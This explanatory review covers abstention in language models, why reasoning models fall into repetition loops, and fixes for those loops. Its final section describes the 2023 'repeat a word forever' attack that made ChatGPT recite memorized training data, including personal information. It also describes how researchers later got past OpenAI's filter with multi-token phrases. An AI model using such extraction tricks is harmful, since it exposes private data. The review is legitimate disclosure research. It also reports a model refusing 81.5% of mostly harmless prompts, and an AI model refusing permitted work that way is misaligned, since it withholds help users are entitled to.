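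Post-training now seems to matter more than size. When asked about made-up businesses, events and products, the previous version of the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model abstained 27% of the time, and version 1.5 abstained 87% of the time. But version 1.5 did not improve on short questions about real subjects. During the later stages of post-training, its refusal rate on a set of mostly harmless prompts that sound dangerous also rose from 3.6% to 81.5%. Some of those prompts deserve a refusal, but the increase suggests that developers can make a model too quick to refuse.

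Kirichenko and colleagues tested how each training stage affects abstention using Tülu 3, a series of models saved after each stage. Instruction tuning and preference training improved abstention on most kinds of questions, contrary to the 2024 finding that instruction-tuned models invented more. They did not improve it on questions that left out necessary details, such as a request for a dog's dose of medicine that didn't give the dog's weight. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then made abstention worse.

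The same study compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they came from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and often filled in missing details themselves. Their chains of thought contained more expressions of uncertainty than their final answers. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model, so prompting can work better than it did in the 2024 experiments. The two reasoning models date from early 2025, and Gemini 4's low rates of wrong answers show that newer systems can avoid the problem.

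### What has happened to repetition

The shift away from repetition is the part of the ordering that has held up best. Of the failures Dasu and colleagues recorded, 66% were confident inventions, 19% came with a warning that the thing might not exist, and in 13% the model solved a different problem without saying so. Only 1.5% were placeholders, repeated text or no answer at all. However, these were single replies, and Ivgi and colleagues saw most repetition after a model had been writing for some time.

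Many of the 1.5% came from two reasoning models that ran out of tokens while thinking. One of them, MiniMax-M3, reached its limit of 16,384 tokens without answering on 28 of 361 prompts. When the researchers raised the limit to 131,072 tokens, it finished 23 of the 28 but used every token on the other five without answering. The researchers describe the original 28 chains of thought as long and coherent, with no repetition loops. In several, the model wrote that it was about to give its final response just as it reached the limit.

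## Why do reasoning models start to repeat themselves?

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) found that 74% of 5,000 passages written by OpenAI's GPT-2 Large with greedy decoding ended in a repeated phrase, compared with 0.3% of human-written texts. Later instruction-tuned models looped much less, but severe repetition returned with reasoning models, which write long chains of thought.

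Training data probably played a part in both changes. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) found a strong correlation between repetition in a model's training text and in its output. Chains of thought are repetitive by nature, since they restate the problem, recheck results and start again after a mistake.

### How often reasoning models loop

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. Each model wrote 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens. A response counted as looping if it contained the same span of 30 tokens at least 20 times.

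The rule is strict because mathematical writing often repeats itself for good reason. When the researchers used a looser rule that counted any span of 10 tokens that appeared 10 times, the rate for QwQ-32B rose from 4% to 49%. Nearly all the extra cases they inspected were false alarms, such as an expression that had to recur throughout the working. But the strict rule misses models that keep restating one idea in new words.

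All nine models looped at low temperatures. With greedy decoding, the rates were as follows:

| Model | Responses that looped |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Qwen, 7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Qwen, 32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Llama, 8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3, 7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
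| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Within each family, larger models looped less. The OpenThinker3 results are especially informative because these models were distilled from QwQ-32B. In distillation, a smaller model (the student) trains on text written by a stronger one (the teacher). A student that learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the gap between 30% and 4% mainly to errors in what the student learned.

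Looping was also more common on harder problems. From each set of 15 contest problems, the researchers classed the five that a model solved most often at temperature 0.8 as easy and the five it solved least often as hard. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 13% of its responses to the easy problems and 51% of its responses to the hard ones.

Microsoft's two Phi-4 models were an exception and looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer, presented it and then got stuck on sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." This looks more like a failure to stop than a failure to make progress, and a model can only fail to stop in this way once it has solved the problem.

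Newer and much larger models also tend to loop less as their size increases. *Jais 3* (2026) describes six Arabic-centric models with between 0.9 and 375 billion parameters. Before their developers trained them not to loop, the smallest looped in 31.1% of responses and the largest in 5.4%, averaged over three fairly low temperatures. However, a model with 36 billion parameters looped more often than one with 32 billion (9.9% against 6.5%), perhaps because it uses only about 4 billion of its parameters for each token.

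During instruction tuning, which used many examples with chains of thought, the looping rate rose in all six models, from an average of 8.2% to 13.8%. This fits the idea that models learn to loop partly from the reasoning they imitate.

Larger models can still loop, however. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) tested four models and found substantial looping in the ones with 26 and 31 billion parameters, on three prompts chosen because they tended to cause loops.

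Long reasoning can cause loops in a model that otherwise has none. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that Qwen3-0.6B never looped with thinking off. With thinking on and a temperature of 0.2, it kept returning to the same step with phrases like "Wait, let me check again", and 13 of 18 responses ran out of tokens. *Circular Reasoning* found that loops of whole statements were far more common in reasoning models than in base or instruction-tuned ones, while loops of digits were equally common in all three.

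### When the useful step is hard and the circular step is easy

One of the looping responses in the study by Pipis and colleagues came from OpenThinker3-1.5B, which was given a probability problem. Twelve letters are paired at random into six two-letter words, with the letters of each word in alphabetical order, and the model had to find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. It correctly counted the possible pairings, but then kept repeating that the letters of each word are in alphabetical order, first in different sentences and finally in the same one, until the response ended.

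The researchers argue that models repeat themselves because the useful next step was hard to learn, whereas restating a known fact was easy. They call the resulting preference for the easy step "risk aversion", although it follows from ordinary training and doesn't require the model to have any attitude to risk.

Their Proposition 3.1 shows how. Imagine training data with *n* kinds of situation, all equally common, each of which calls for a different hard step. In every situation, the training text takes the right hard step with probability 1 − *p* and the same easy step with probability *p*. Now take a learner that can't tell the situations apart. It has to use one set of probabilities for all of them: *q*₀ for the easy step and *q*₁ to *q*ₙ for the hard ones. Training minimises its average loss:

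L = −p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) × (log q₁ + … + log qₙ)

Since the probabilities must sum to one, the loss is lowest when each probability is proportional to the weight in front of its logarithm. The weights already sum to one, so the solution is *q*₀ = *p* for the easy step and (1 − *p*)/*n* for each hard step. The learner therefore matches how often each step occurs across the whole training set.

Suppose *p* is 0.3 and *n* is 5. The training text makes progress 70% of the time, so greedy decoding from its true probabilities would always move forward. The learner divides that 0.7 among five steps that look alike to it, giving each 0.14. The easy step keeps its 0.30 and is now the most probable. If the easy step is circular, it leads back to much the same position, where greedy decoding is likely to select it again.

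The easy step overtakes the hard ones as soon as

p > (1 − p)/n, which is the same as n > (1 − p)/p.

For *p* = 0.3, the threshold is 7/3, or about 2.3 indistinguishable hard steps. With two, each gets a probability of 0.35 and the model still moves forward, but with three, each gets about 0.23, which is less than the circular step's 0.3, so the model loops. If the circular step appeared only 1% of the time in the training text, the model would need more than 99 indistinguishable hard steps before it looped.

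The formula may explain several patterns in real models. A harder problem corresponds to a larger *n*. A smaller model probably confuses more situations with one another, which also makes *n* larger. Instruction-tuned models may loop less because their training answers rarely backtrack or restate things, which keeps *p* small.

### The star-graph experiment

It is hard to list every step a model could take in the middle of a mathematics problem, so Pipis and colleagues built a task in which they could count the possible steps. The task uses a star-shaped graph with five spokes, each four steps long, running outwards from a central point called the root. A separate start point leads to the root. The model receives a list of all the connections, with randomly assigned labels, and the names of the start point and the goal, which is at the end of one spoke. It then has to write a route between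 them.

At each point, the training routes moved one step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Moving forward is easy at every point except the root, because there is only one outgoing connection and the model can look it up in the list. At the root, the model has to choose among five spokes, and nothing nearby indicates which one contains the goal.

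The researchers trained a 12-layer network with about 85 million parameters on two million of these routes. Under the proposition, a network that can't distinguish the five spokes should assign a probability of 0.14 to each and 0.30 to the jump back. With greedy decoding, the trained network often shuttled between the start and the root. It reached the goal in 5.48% of tests, whereas choosing a spoke at random would have reached it in 20%.

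With the spokes shortened to two steps, the network learned to choose the right spoke. The loops disappeared, and accuracy was close to 100%.

They also used the short spokes to test the effect of network size. With a larger set of possible labels, the 12-layer network still never looped under greedy decoding. A two-layer network jumped from the root back to the start about 10 times per test, and a one-layer network about 53 times. The small networks also overestimated the probability of this easy step. In an average route, the two-layer network gave the jump a probability of 0.36 and the one-layer network 0.53, although the training routes took it only 30% of the time. Proposition 3.1 doesn't predict this overestimate. The researchers suspect that networks overestimate the jump because it is common and simple to learn.

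After a reader pointed out a bug in the training code, Pipis and colleagues retrained the networks and corrected their figures. Some details changed, including how widely networks overestimated the jump, but the main conclusions stayed the same.

### Returning to the same mistake

A model can also loop while making progress if it keeps choosing the same wrong line of reasoning. OpenThinker3-1.5B did this when counting the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. It correctly worked out that the four digits in odd positions must sum to 18, and so must the four in even positions. It then set aside the last digit, which is in an even position, but still required the other three even-position digits to sum to 18 instead of 18 minus the last digit.

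This implied that the last digit was 0, which isn't one of the available digits. The model identified the contradiction and started again, but it made the same mistake and reached the same contradiction. It repeated this cycle about five more times.

The training routes in the star graph were changed to study this pattern. Each new route left the root along one of the five spokes, chosen with equal probability, followed it to the end, and returned to the root if the goal wasn't there. The correct probability for each spoke at the root is therefore 0.2, so the network has no hard choice to learn.

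The trained network gave the spokes slightly uneven probabilities, and the unevenness persisted. The same spoke ranked first on 80% of consecutive visits to the root, compared with about 20% if the errors were independent. Because greedy decoding always picks the most probable option, this slight unevenness led the network to choose the same spoke again and again. On average, the network entered its most-visited spoke about 12 times per test, and it reached the goal in only 44% of tests.

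The network's preference must come at least partly from what it learned in training. Copying its own earlier choice can't explain why the second-ranked spoke also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, because greedy decoding never selected that spoke.

A third version of the task combines correlated errors with a hard choice. The star has ten spokes, and the training routes take the correct spoke with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong ones with probability 0.125. After returning from a wrong spoke, the network can recognise that spoke from the route so far, so it can learn its true probability of 0.125. It can't tell the other nine apart, so it has to divide the remaining 0.875 equally among them, giving each 0.097 and leaving the spoke that has already failed as the most probable choice. As this calculation predicts, the trained network looped heavily, and it reached the goal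 in only 15% of tests with greedy decoding.

Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, measured how often reasoning models return to a step they have already rejected. They examined only chains of thought that failed to solve an AIME 2025 problem. With greedy decoding, this happened in 83% of the failures from a distilled Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, 52% of those from the 7-billion version and 44% of those from the 14-billion version. The rates fell to 48%, 38% and 28% with nucleus sampling (Holtzman et al., 2019), which samples only from the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total, such as 0.95.

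Wolf and colleagues also show mathematically why finding a contradiction may not help. They treat reasoning as a tree of possible steps, where rejecting a step rules out everything that follows from it. Rejecting an early mistake therefore eliminates a large part of the tree, while rejecting only the last few steps eliminates very little. In their analysis, if a solution has 20 steps and the model finds errors only in the second half, its chance of choosing the right first step can stay the same for about a thousand attempts. OpenThinker3 had a similar problem with the eight digits, because it rejected the contradiction each time but kept the assumption that had caused it.

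### Can the teacher escape?

If loops come from what the student failed to learn, its teacher should do better when continuing the same text. Pipis and colleagues tested this by cutting off text from the student, OpenThinker3-1.5B, at three points and having both models continue it. They generated five greedy continuations from each model, then sampled 50 more at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 judged whether each sampled continuation made real progress.

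| Where the text was cut | Teacher, greedy decoding | Student, useful samples | Teacher, useful samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters problem, just before the final loop | Escaped | 1 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| Digits problem, at the first contradiction | Escaped | 19 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Digits problem, as the final loop began | Got stuck | 10 of 50 | 34 of 50 |

In the letters problem, all five of the student's greedy continuations looped again. None of the teacher's did, though some missed a case and reached a wrong answer. At the first contradiction in the digits problem, the teacher found the mistake and solved the problem every time.

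The last row complicates this explanation. By that point, the student had repeated the same error several times and kept rechecking a list of sums. Given this text, the teacher fell into the same loop in all five greedy continuations. The teacher may have its own gaps in learning, or the student's confused text may have caused the loop.

In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence that the preceding text affects looping. When they gave a teacher model text in which a student model was already looping, the teacher continued the loop in 93% of cases with greedy decoding. A stronger model's advantage therefore seems to be mainly that it enters fewer loops, and much less that it escapes them once the text is full of repetition.

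On-policy distillation can make repetition worse. In this form of distillation, the student writes its own responses, and the teacher assigns a probability to every token in them. Yu and colleagues found that this training raised the share of repetitive responses from 16.8% to 48.4%. Once a student had repeated a phrase often enough, the teacher also gave the next repetition a high probability, so training did little to discourage it. One student wrote "I hope it is correct" 149 times. OpenThinker3 learned from text that its teacher had written, so this problem can't explain its loops.

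### From the star graph to real reasoning

The star graph shows that both kinds of learning error can cause loops, but not how many of the loops in real models these errors cause. Pipis and colleagues closely examined two responses from one small model, and measured only whether the teacher made progress more often than the student. They did not show that the student had spread its probability over many useful steps it couldn't tell apart, which Proposition 3.1 requires.

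That would be difficult to show. In the graph, a step is one token, but a step in a proof may take several sentences, and a model can word it in many ways. Greedy decoding also compares single tokens, not whole steps. If five hard steps all began with the word "So", that word would have their combined probability of 0.7, and greedy decoding would choose it over the circular step, which has 0.3. The model might still choose the wrong hard step afterwards, but it wouldn't necessarily loop.

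The graph also separates causes that probably act together in practice. Mistakes accumulate over thousands of tokens, and a repeated phrase becomes more probable each time it appears, an effect called self-reinforcement. Pipis and colleagues think self-reinforcement strengthens a loop that has begun for some other reason.

Their account also relies heavily on a student model learning from a teacher, whereas many reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning on their own attempts. The researchers argue that this resembles distillation, because the model learns from its best attempts and so from a better version of itself. They offer little evidence for this beyond the finding that Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which received some reinforcement learning, looped about as often as the version without it.

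### Why a higher temperature hides the fault

Companies that release reasoning models usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1, partly to avoid loops, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). Raising the temperature reduces looping but doesn't eliminate it. The 7-billion-parameter model in *Jais 3*, before it was trained against loops, looped in 18.8% of responses at temperature 0.1 and 7.7% at 0.6.

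The earlier example shows what temperature does and doesn't change. The one circular step has a probability of 0.30 and the five hard steps have 0.14 each, but only one of the hard steps is correct in any given situation.

| Temperature | Circular step | Correct hard step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

At temperature 0.2, the chance of taking the circular step ten times in a row is about 35%. At temperature 1, it is about six in a million, and long loops practically disappear. But the correct step still has a probability of only 0.14, compared with 0.7 in the training text. No temperature can raise it above one in six, because the correct step is one of five equally probable steps, and changing the temperature keeps them equally probable.

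The model therefore stops looping but wanders. In one version of the star-graph task, the training routes sometimes tried a wrong spoke before finding the right one. At temperature 1, the trained network's routes averaged 67.4 steps, compared with the 24.6 a perfect learner would average. Under the same length limit, the network reached the goal in 72% of tests, while a perfect learner would almost always reach it.

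Raising the temperature works much better when the learned probabilities are nearly right. In the task with five equally likely spokes, a little randomness overcame the network's slight bias, and accuracy rose from 44% to about 99%. At temperature 1, the routes were as short as a perfect learner's.

Real models seem to have at least some of the larger errors. The OpenThinker3 students rarely looped at high temperatures, but their responses were still considerably longer than their teacher's. Raising the temperature further can also reduce accuracy. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* reports that, with thinking turned off, Qwen3-0.6B solved between 42% and 48% of 20 problems at every temperature from 0.2 to 1, but only 18% at 1.3. A low looping rate at the recommended temperature is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the steps it needs. Comparing the length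 of its reasoning with a stronger model's is a better check.

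## Why can a model not leave a loop once it is in one?

A hard step may explain why a model starts to repeat itself, but self-reinforcement can keep the loop going long after that step has stopped mattering.

### Each repetition makes the next one more likely

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured self-reinforcement directly. They trained a model with 750 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, then gave it the same sentence up to 100 times in a row. With the sentence "I love oranges", for example, they could compare the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love".

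One earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its tokens. With more copies, the average probability kept rising until it levelled off. This happened with sentences from Wikipedia and books, and even with strings of random tokens, so the repeated text doesn't have to make sense.

The probability of a sentence rose faster if it was higher to begin with. Greedy decoding produces high-probability sentences, which may be one reason it leads to so many loops. Human writers almost never repeat a whole sentence straight away, and only 0.02% of the sentences in the training articles were immediate repeats. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model had learned copying as a shortcut. Copying is often useful, since a name that appears once in an article will probably appear again, but the model also copied whole sentences.

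That model is old and small, but later ones behave the same way. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of 16,000 sentences and let them continue with greedy decoding. The output became repetitive in 82% of cases, and probability rose and entropy fell over successive cycles. Pipis and colleagues saw the same growing certainty in reasoning models.

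### The odds of escaping

Sampling can in principle end a loop at any token, because tokens that would break it still have some probability. Suppose the repeated span is 20 tokens long and each token has a probability of 0.99. The chance of another full cycle is then 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, so the model completes about 4.5 more cycles on average (0.82 / (1 − 0.82)).

| Probability of each token | Chance of another full cycle | Average number of further cycles |
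|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 4.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 50 |
| 0.9999 | 0.998 | 500 |

Each row of the table assumes a fixed probability, but a loop reinforces itself as it continues, which moves it down the table. If a model doesn't escape in the first few cycles, it therefore becomes less likely to escape in each later one.

Common sampling settings make escape even harder. If the next token in the loop has a probability of 0.999 and there is only one alternative, the odds against leaving are 999 to 1. A temperature of 0.6 raises those odds to about 100,000 to 1. If every token in a 20-token loop has those odds, the loop will repeat roughly 5,000 more times on average. Nucleus sampling can make escape impossible. With a threshold of 0.95, it excludes every other token when the most likely one has a probability of at least 0.95. Once every token in the loop reaches that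 level, sampling gives the same result as greedy decoding.

A model that escapes a loop may fall back into it, because the repeated text is still in the context. GPT-5.4-mini, for instance, described Depwire and then went straight back to Repotoire.

### Where self-reinforcement comes from

*What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two competing explanations for loops, repetition in the training text and copying circuits inside the trained network. The best-known of these circuits are induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. The explanations overlap because a network learns its circuits from data. The paper cites evidence that induction heads form only if word pairs recur often enough in the training text.

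Pipis and colleagues tested the role of training data in their star-graph task. They replaced one training route in a thousand with a route that only went back and forth between the start and the root. When a network trained on this mixture began to loop, its probability of jumping back to the start rose towards 1. In a network trained without the looping routes, that probability stayed roughly constant.

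A short calculation shows how so few examples can have such a large effect. At first, the odds are 999 to 1 in favour of an ordinary route. An ordinary route goes forward to the root and straight back to the start with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while a looping route always does. Each round trip therefore multiplies the odds of a looping route by about 4.8. After five round trips, the odds are about 2.5 to 1 in favour of a looping route, and after ten they are about 6,000 to 1.

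A network that predicts its training data well should predict that a long loop will continue. The same may be true of ordinary language models. If a web page has already repeated a line ten times, the next line will probably be the same, and a model that has learned this will apply it to its own output.

Mahaut and Franzon looked for the attention heads involved in looping. They compared loops that arose naturally with loops they caused by putting a phrase in the prompt twice, so that the model wrote the same text in both cases. Two heads promoted repetition in both kinds of loop. In natural loops, these heads became strongly active only at the second cycle, when the context contained two identical copies. Nearly all the other heads pushed at least slightly towards repetition in natural loops, while some pushed against it in prompted loops. They estimated each head's contribution from its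 output and didn't switch any heads off, so this evidence is correlational.

### Loops on difficult tasks

*Circular Reasoning* introduced LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks that tend to make reasoning models loop. GPT-5 wrote the tasks, 100 of each of seven kinds. Three kinds involve long arithmetic, such as calculating a square root to hundreds of decimal places. The others are truth-teller puzzles, puzzles about what other people know, route planning and the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between rods.

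The researchers counted two kinds of loop. In a numerical loop, the model repeats a digit or group of digits for more than 500 tokens. In a statement loop, it repeats a sentence or group of sentences. The worst open model, a distilled Qwen with 7 billion parameters, looped on 62% of the tasks at a temperature of 0.6. With thinking on, Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3%, and each had statement loops on two of the 700 tasks. Anthropic and Google have since replaced both models.

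These rates are weak evidence of how often models loop in ordinary use, because the researchers chose tasks that cause loops. On the AIME 2025 problems, none of the open models looped more than 10% of the time at the same temperature.

The numerical rates may also include correct answers. One task asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros. A model that writes one digit per token and answers correctly would count as looping under the benchmark's definition.

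A truth-teller puzzle shows how a statement loop can develop. Twelve people each make a claim about the others, and the model has to work out who is lying. Qwen3-32B found both of the puzzle's consistent solutions, but reasoned that such puzzles usually have only one, so it must have made a mistake. It looked for the mistake, found the same two solutions, wrote "I'm at a loss" and started again. Eventually it repeated the same passage word for word.

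Some tasks have no solution. In one, the model has to move 18 discs to another rod while moving the smallest disc only once. That disc starts on top of the stack, so it has to move first, but it also has to arrive last.

### Ideas repeat before words do

The researchers examined what happens inside the models during a loop, mainly in a distilled Qwen with 14 billion parameters and in Qwen3-8B. They averaged the network's internal state over each sentence, then sorted the sentences into 200 clusters of similar states. Before the text began to repeat exactly, the model was already cycling regularly through the same few clusters. The sentences still used different words but kept returning to the same ideas. The researchers based an early-warning method on this semantic repetition.

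Many of the repeated sentences, such as "Wait, let me think differently," expressed doubt or announced a new attempt. In a comparison of 50 looping and 50 normal responses, words such as "But" and "Wait" were most common just before exact repetition began. They also received the largest share of the model's attention at that point.

*Circular Reasoning* concludes that this shift in attention drives statement loops, but the comparison can't establish that. A model may write "But" and "Wait" more often because it is already stuck. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B also uses these words at ordinary turning points in successful reasoning.

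The researchers found that entropy fell when exact repetition began. They also measured how similar the internal states for the same token were from one cycle to the next, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The similarity rose to nearly 1, and the remaining differences almost disappeared. Simple classifiers could distinguish looping states from normal ones in these two models with over 99% accuracy.

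These results show that a loop is easy to recognise from the network's internal state, but they don't explain what causes it. A network that reads nearly the same text twice should end up in nearly the same state, and a classifier may likewise be detecting only the effect of the repetition.

The attention pattern offers a more specific explanation for why loops last. The models gave most of their attention to the first few tokens in the context and the most recent 128. That pattern works well in ordinary writing, but in a loop with a 20-token cycle, the last 128 tokens contain only about six copies of the same span. The earlier text that might help the model escape is still in the context, but it has little influence on the next token.

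### Do larger models loop less?

*Circular Reasoning* reports no significant relationship between size and looping, while Pipis and colleagues found that larger models in the same family looped less. Much of this disagreement disappears when the two kinds of loop are separated. The LoopBench rates at temperature 0.6 were as follows:

| Model | Statement loops | Numerical loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
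| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 44.9% | 17.1% | 62.0% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 37.1% | 19.1% | 56.3% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 10.4% | 18.9% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 5.4% | 22.0% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3, 32B | 4.3% | 26.4% | 30.7% |

In both families, larger models had fewer statement loops, but among the Qwen3 models, numerical loops increased with size and cancelled out the improvement. This may be because larger models more often write out hundreds of digits, though nobody has tested this. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, which makes numerical loops much less likely, so Pipis and colleagues probably saw mostly statement loops, which become rarer with size.

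The two studies also used different decoding settings. Pipis and colleagues found the clearest differences with greedy decoding. The LoopBench tests of open models always used some randomness and a mild repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens the model has already used. The 32-billion-parameter distilled Qwen looped on 37% of AIME responses in the study by Pipis and colleagues and about 7% in LoopBench.

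Size is a poor guide to looping when comparing models from different families. A version of Qwen3-8B distilled from a later DeepSeek model looped on only 15% of LoopBench tasks, far less than the much larger distilled Qwen. Even within Google's Gemma 4 family, looping shows no clear trend with size. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, the smallest Gemma 4 model looped in 13 of 128 responses to requests for long factual lists, and the largest in 14. Training and the type of task can therefore matter more than size.

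### Breaking a loop from outside

An intervention can show whether something sustains a loop or merely accompanies it. *Circular Reasoning* tested only one, which was to insert new text. After a model had repeated a group of digits 20 times or a statement three times, the researchers added a line such as "Conclude now and provide the answer." Depending on the model, 58% to 82% of the responses then finished their chain of thought within 4,000 tokens. So new text can often break a loop, but the test counted any finished chain of thought as a success, even if the answer was wrong. It also didn't compare the instruction with an unrelated sentence, which might have worked just as well.

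Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the role of attention more directly in *LoopGuard*. While a model writes, the serving software stores the network's calculations for earlier tokens in a cache, and attention reads from it. Their method, LoopGuard, monitors the output and, when it detects a persistent loop, removes the repeated section from the cache but keeps the start of the prompt and a sample of the other earlier text. They tested it on two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, with prompts designed to cause loops. LoopGuard reduced the share of responses that looped from between 93.5% and 100% with the full cache to between 1.3% and 2.7%.

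Two comparisons support the idea that access to the repeated text sustains the loop. Removing parts of the cache whether or not the model was looping still left 80% of responses in loops. A standard memory-saving method, which keeps the tokens that receive the most attention, made loops slightly more common on the tasks where not every response already looped. In a loop, those tokens are often the repeated ones.

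However, LoopGuard usually had to intervene three to five times per response. Removing the repeated text ended the loop, but the model often started looping again, presumably because the task was just as difficult as before. The result is good evidence about what keeps a loop going in small models, but weaker evidence about what starts one.

Other researchers have changed the network itself. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* describes a typical failure in the smallest Gemma 4 model, which was asked to list the 88 constellations. The first 47 entries were mostly correct, and the remaining 41 were all "Volans". Reversing the effect of a single neuron eliminated all 13 of this model's loops on the prompts used to find the neuron. In 96 new responses to mostly reworded prompts, though, the same change reduced the number of loops only from 6 to 4, fixing five responses and causing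 three others to loop.

Edits tailored to each of the four Gemma models worked better, reducing loops on the new responses from 46 to 12 out of 384. To check that the choice of components mattered, the researchers also made random edits of the same size in the same layers. The chosen edits clearly beat the random ones in some models and settings, but not in the 26-billion-parameter model. The method for finding important neurons also ranked them very differently for different loops, even on the same prompt. Some components evidently help cause loops, but the study found no single circuit responsible for all of them.

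Work on other models supports this. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) found that activating certain internal features increased repetition in three older models. In *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics* (2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues reduced loop rates by 57% on average by weakening selected signals in early layers. They mostly tested models that process images as well as text, using inputs designed to cause loops.

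Stopping the repetition doesn't necessarily let the model finish its task. In Qwen3.5-4B, an edit to 100 neurons removed the detected repetition from 111 responses, but 54 of those still ran to the token limit. With longer limits, the two larger Gemma models often replaced exact repetition with endless self-correction. One generated thousands of tokens while attempting to give the title of a television episode, and at one point wrote "I am looping". The edit had made it less likely to repeat the same words but hadn't supplied the missing title.

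## When does a derailed model recite its training data?

Repetition usually reinforces itself, but a long run of a single token can instead lead a model to stop repeating. In 2023, researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. It wrote the word several hundred times, then switched to unrelated text, a change the researchers called divergence. Most of the new text was nonsense, but a small part matched existing documents word for word.

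### What ChatGPT recited

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, tested gpt-3.5-turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT at the time. For $200 in usage fees, they recovered over 10,000 different memorized passages. A revised version of the paper, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports 27,171. The longest passage, a website's terms of service, was over 4,000 characters long. Others came from novels, poems, research papers and computer code. In a check of 15,000 responses, 16.9% contained memorized personal information, such as phone numbers and email addresses.

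OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the researchers compared the model's output with nine terabytes of public web text. They counted a passage as memorized if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched. To choose that number, they checked news articles newer than the web text. Apart from direct quotations, the articles never shared more than 25 consecutive tokens with it, so they doubled that figure to be safe. Coincidental matches are therefore very unlikely, but the method misses any passage that isn't in the nine terabytes. When the researchers searched the web by hand for text from 494 responses, they found copied passages in 150 of them, while the automatic method had found copied passages in 70.

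Without repetition prompts, only 0.02% of ChatGPT's tokens belonged to passages copied from its training data. Repetition prompts raised that rate about 150-fold. The table compares ChatGPT with three other models, which the researchers tested without repetition prompts. One of these, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, is a related OpenAI model that follows instructions but doesn't hold conversations.

| Model | Tokens in copied passages |
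|---|---|
| ChatGPT, ordinary prompts | 0.02% |
| ChatGPT, repetition prompts | about 3% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 0.85% |
| Llama 1, 65B | 0.79% |
| Pythia, 6.9B | 0.55% |

ChatGPT had memorized more than its low rate under ordinary prompts suggested. The researchers took the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered and gave the model each one without its last 50 tokens. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly, although it had written all of them before. The instruct model completed 75%. Post-training had apparently made the memorized text harder to extract without removing it.

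Some words led to over 100 times as much memorized text as others. Words of more than one token never caused divergence in these tests, and ChatGPT either kept repeating them or objected that the task was unproductive. Nasr and colleagues measured the probability of another repetition in the instruct model, because OpenAI didn't publish token probabilities for the chat model. After about 250 repetitions of a one-token word, the probability fell rapidly from 90% to below 0.1%. For words of two or three tokens, it was still above 99% after several thousand repetitions. Most loops that models fall into by themselves repeat a phrase or a sentence, which may be one reason they last so long.

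### OpenAI's response and later models

The researchers told OpenAI about the problem on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. By the time they published, OpenAI had started to reject prompts that contained many copies of one token, according to *Bye Bye Bye*, a report by Dropbox security researchers Breitenbach and Wood (2024). ChatGPT also began to flag requests to repeat a word forever as a violation of its terms of service, as 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words 'Forever'* describes.

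The filter was too narrow. Only one-token words had worked in the original tests, but in January 2024 Breitenbach and Wood found that repeated phrases of more than one token could also make GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 recite training text, including a passage from the Book of Genesis. OpenAI confirmed the finding and had extended the filter by 29 January.

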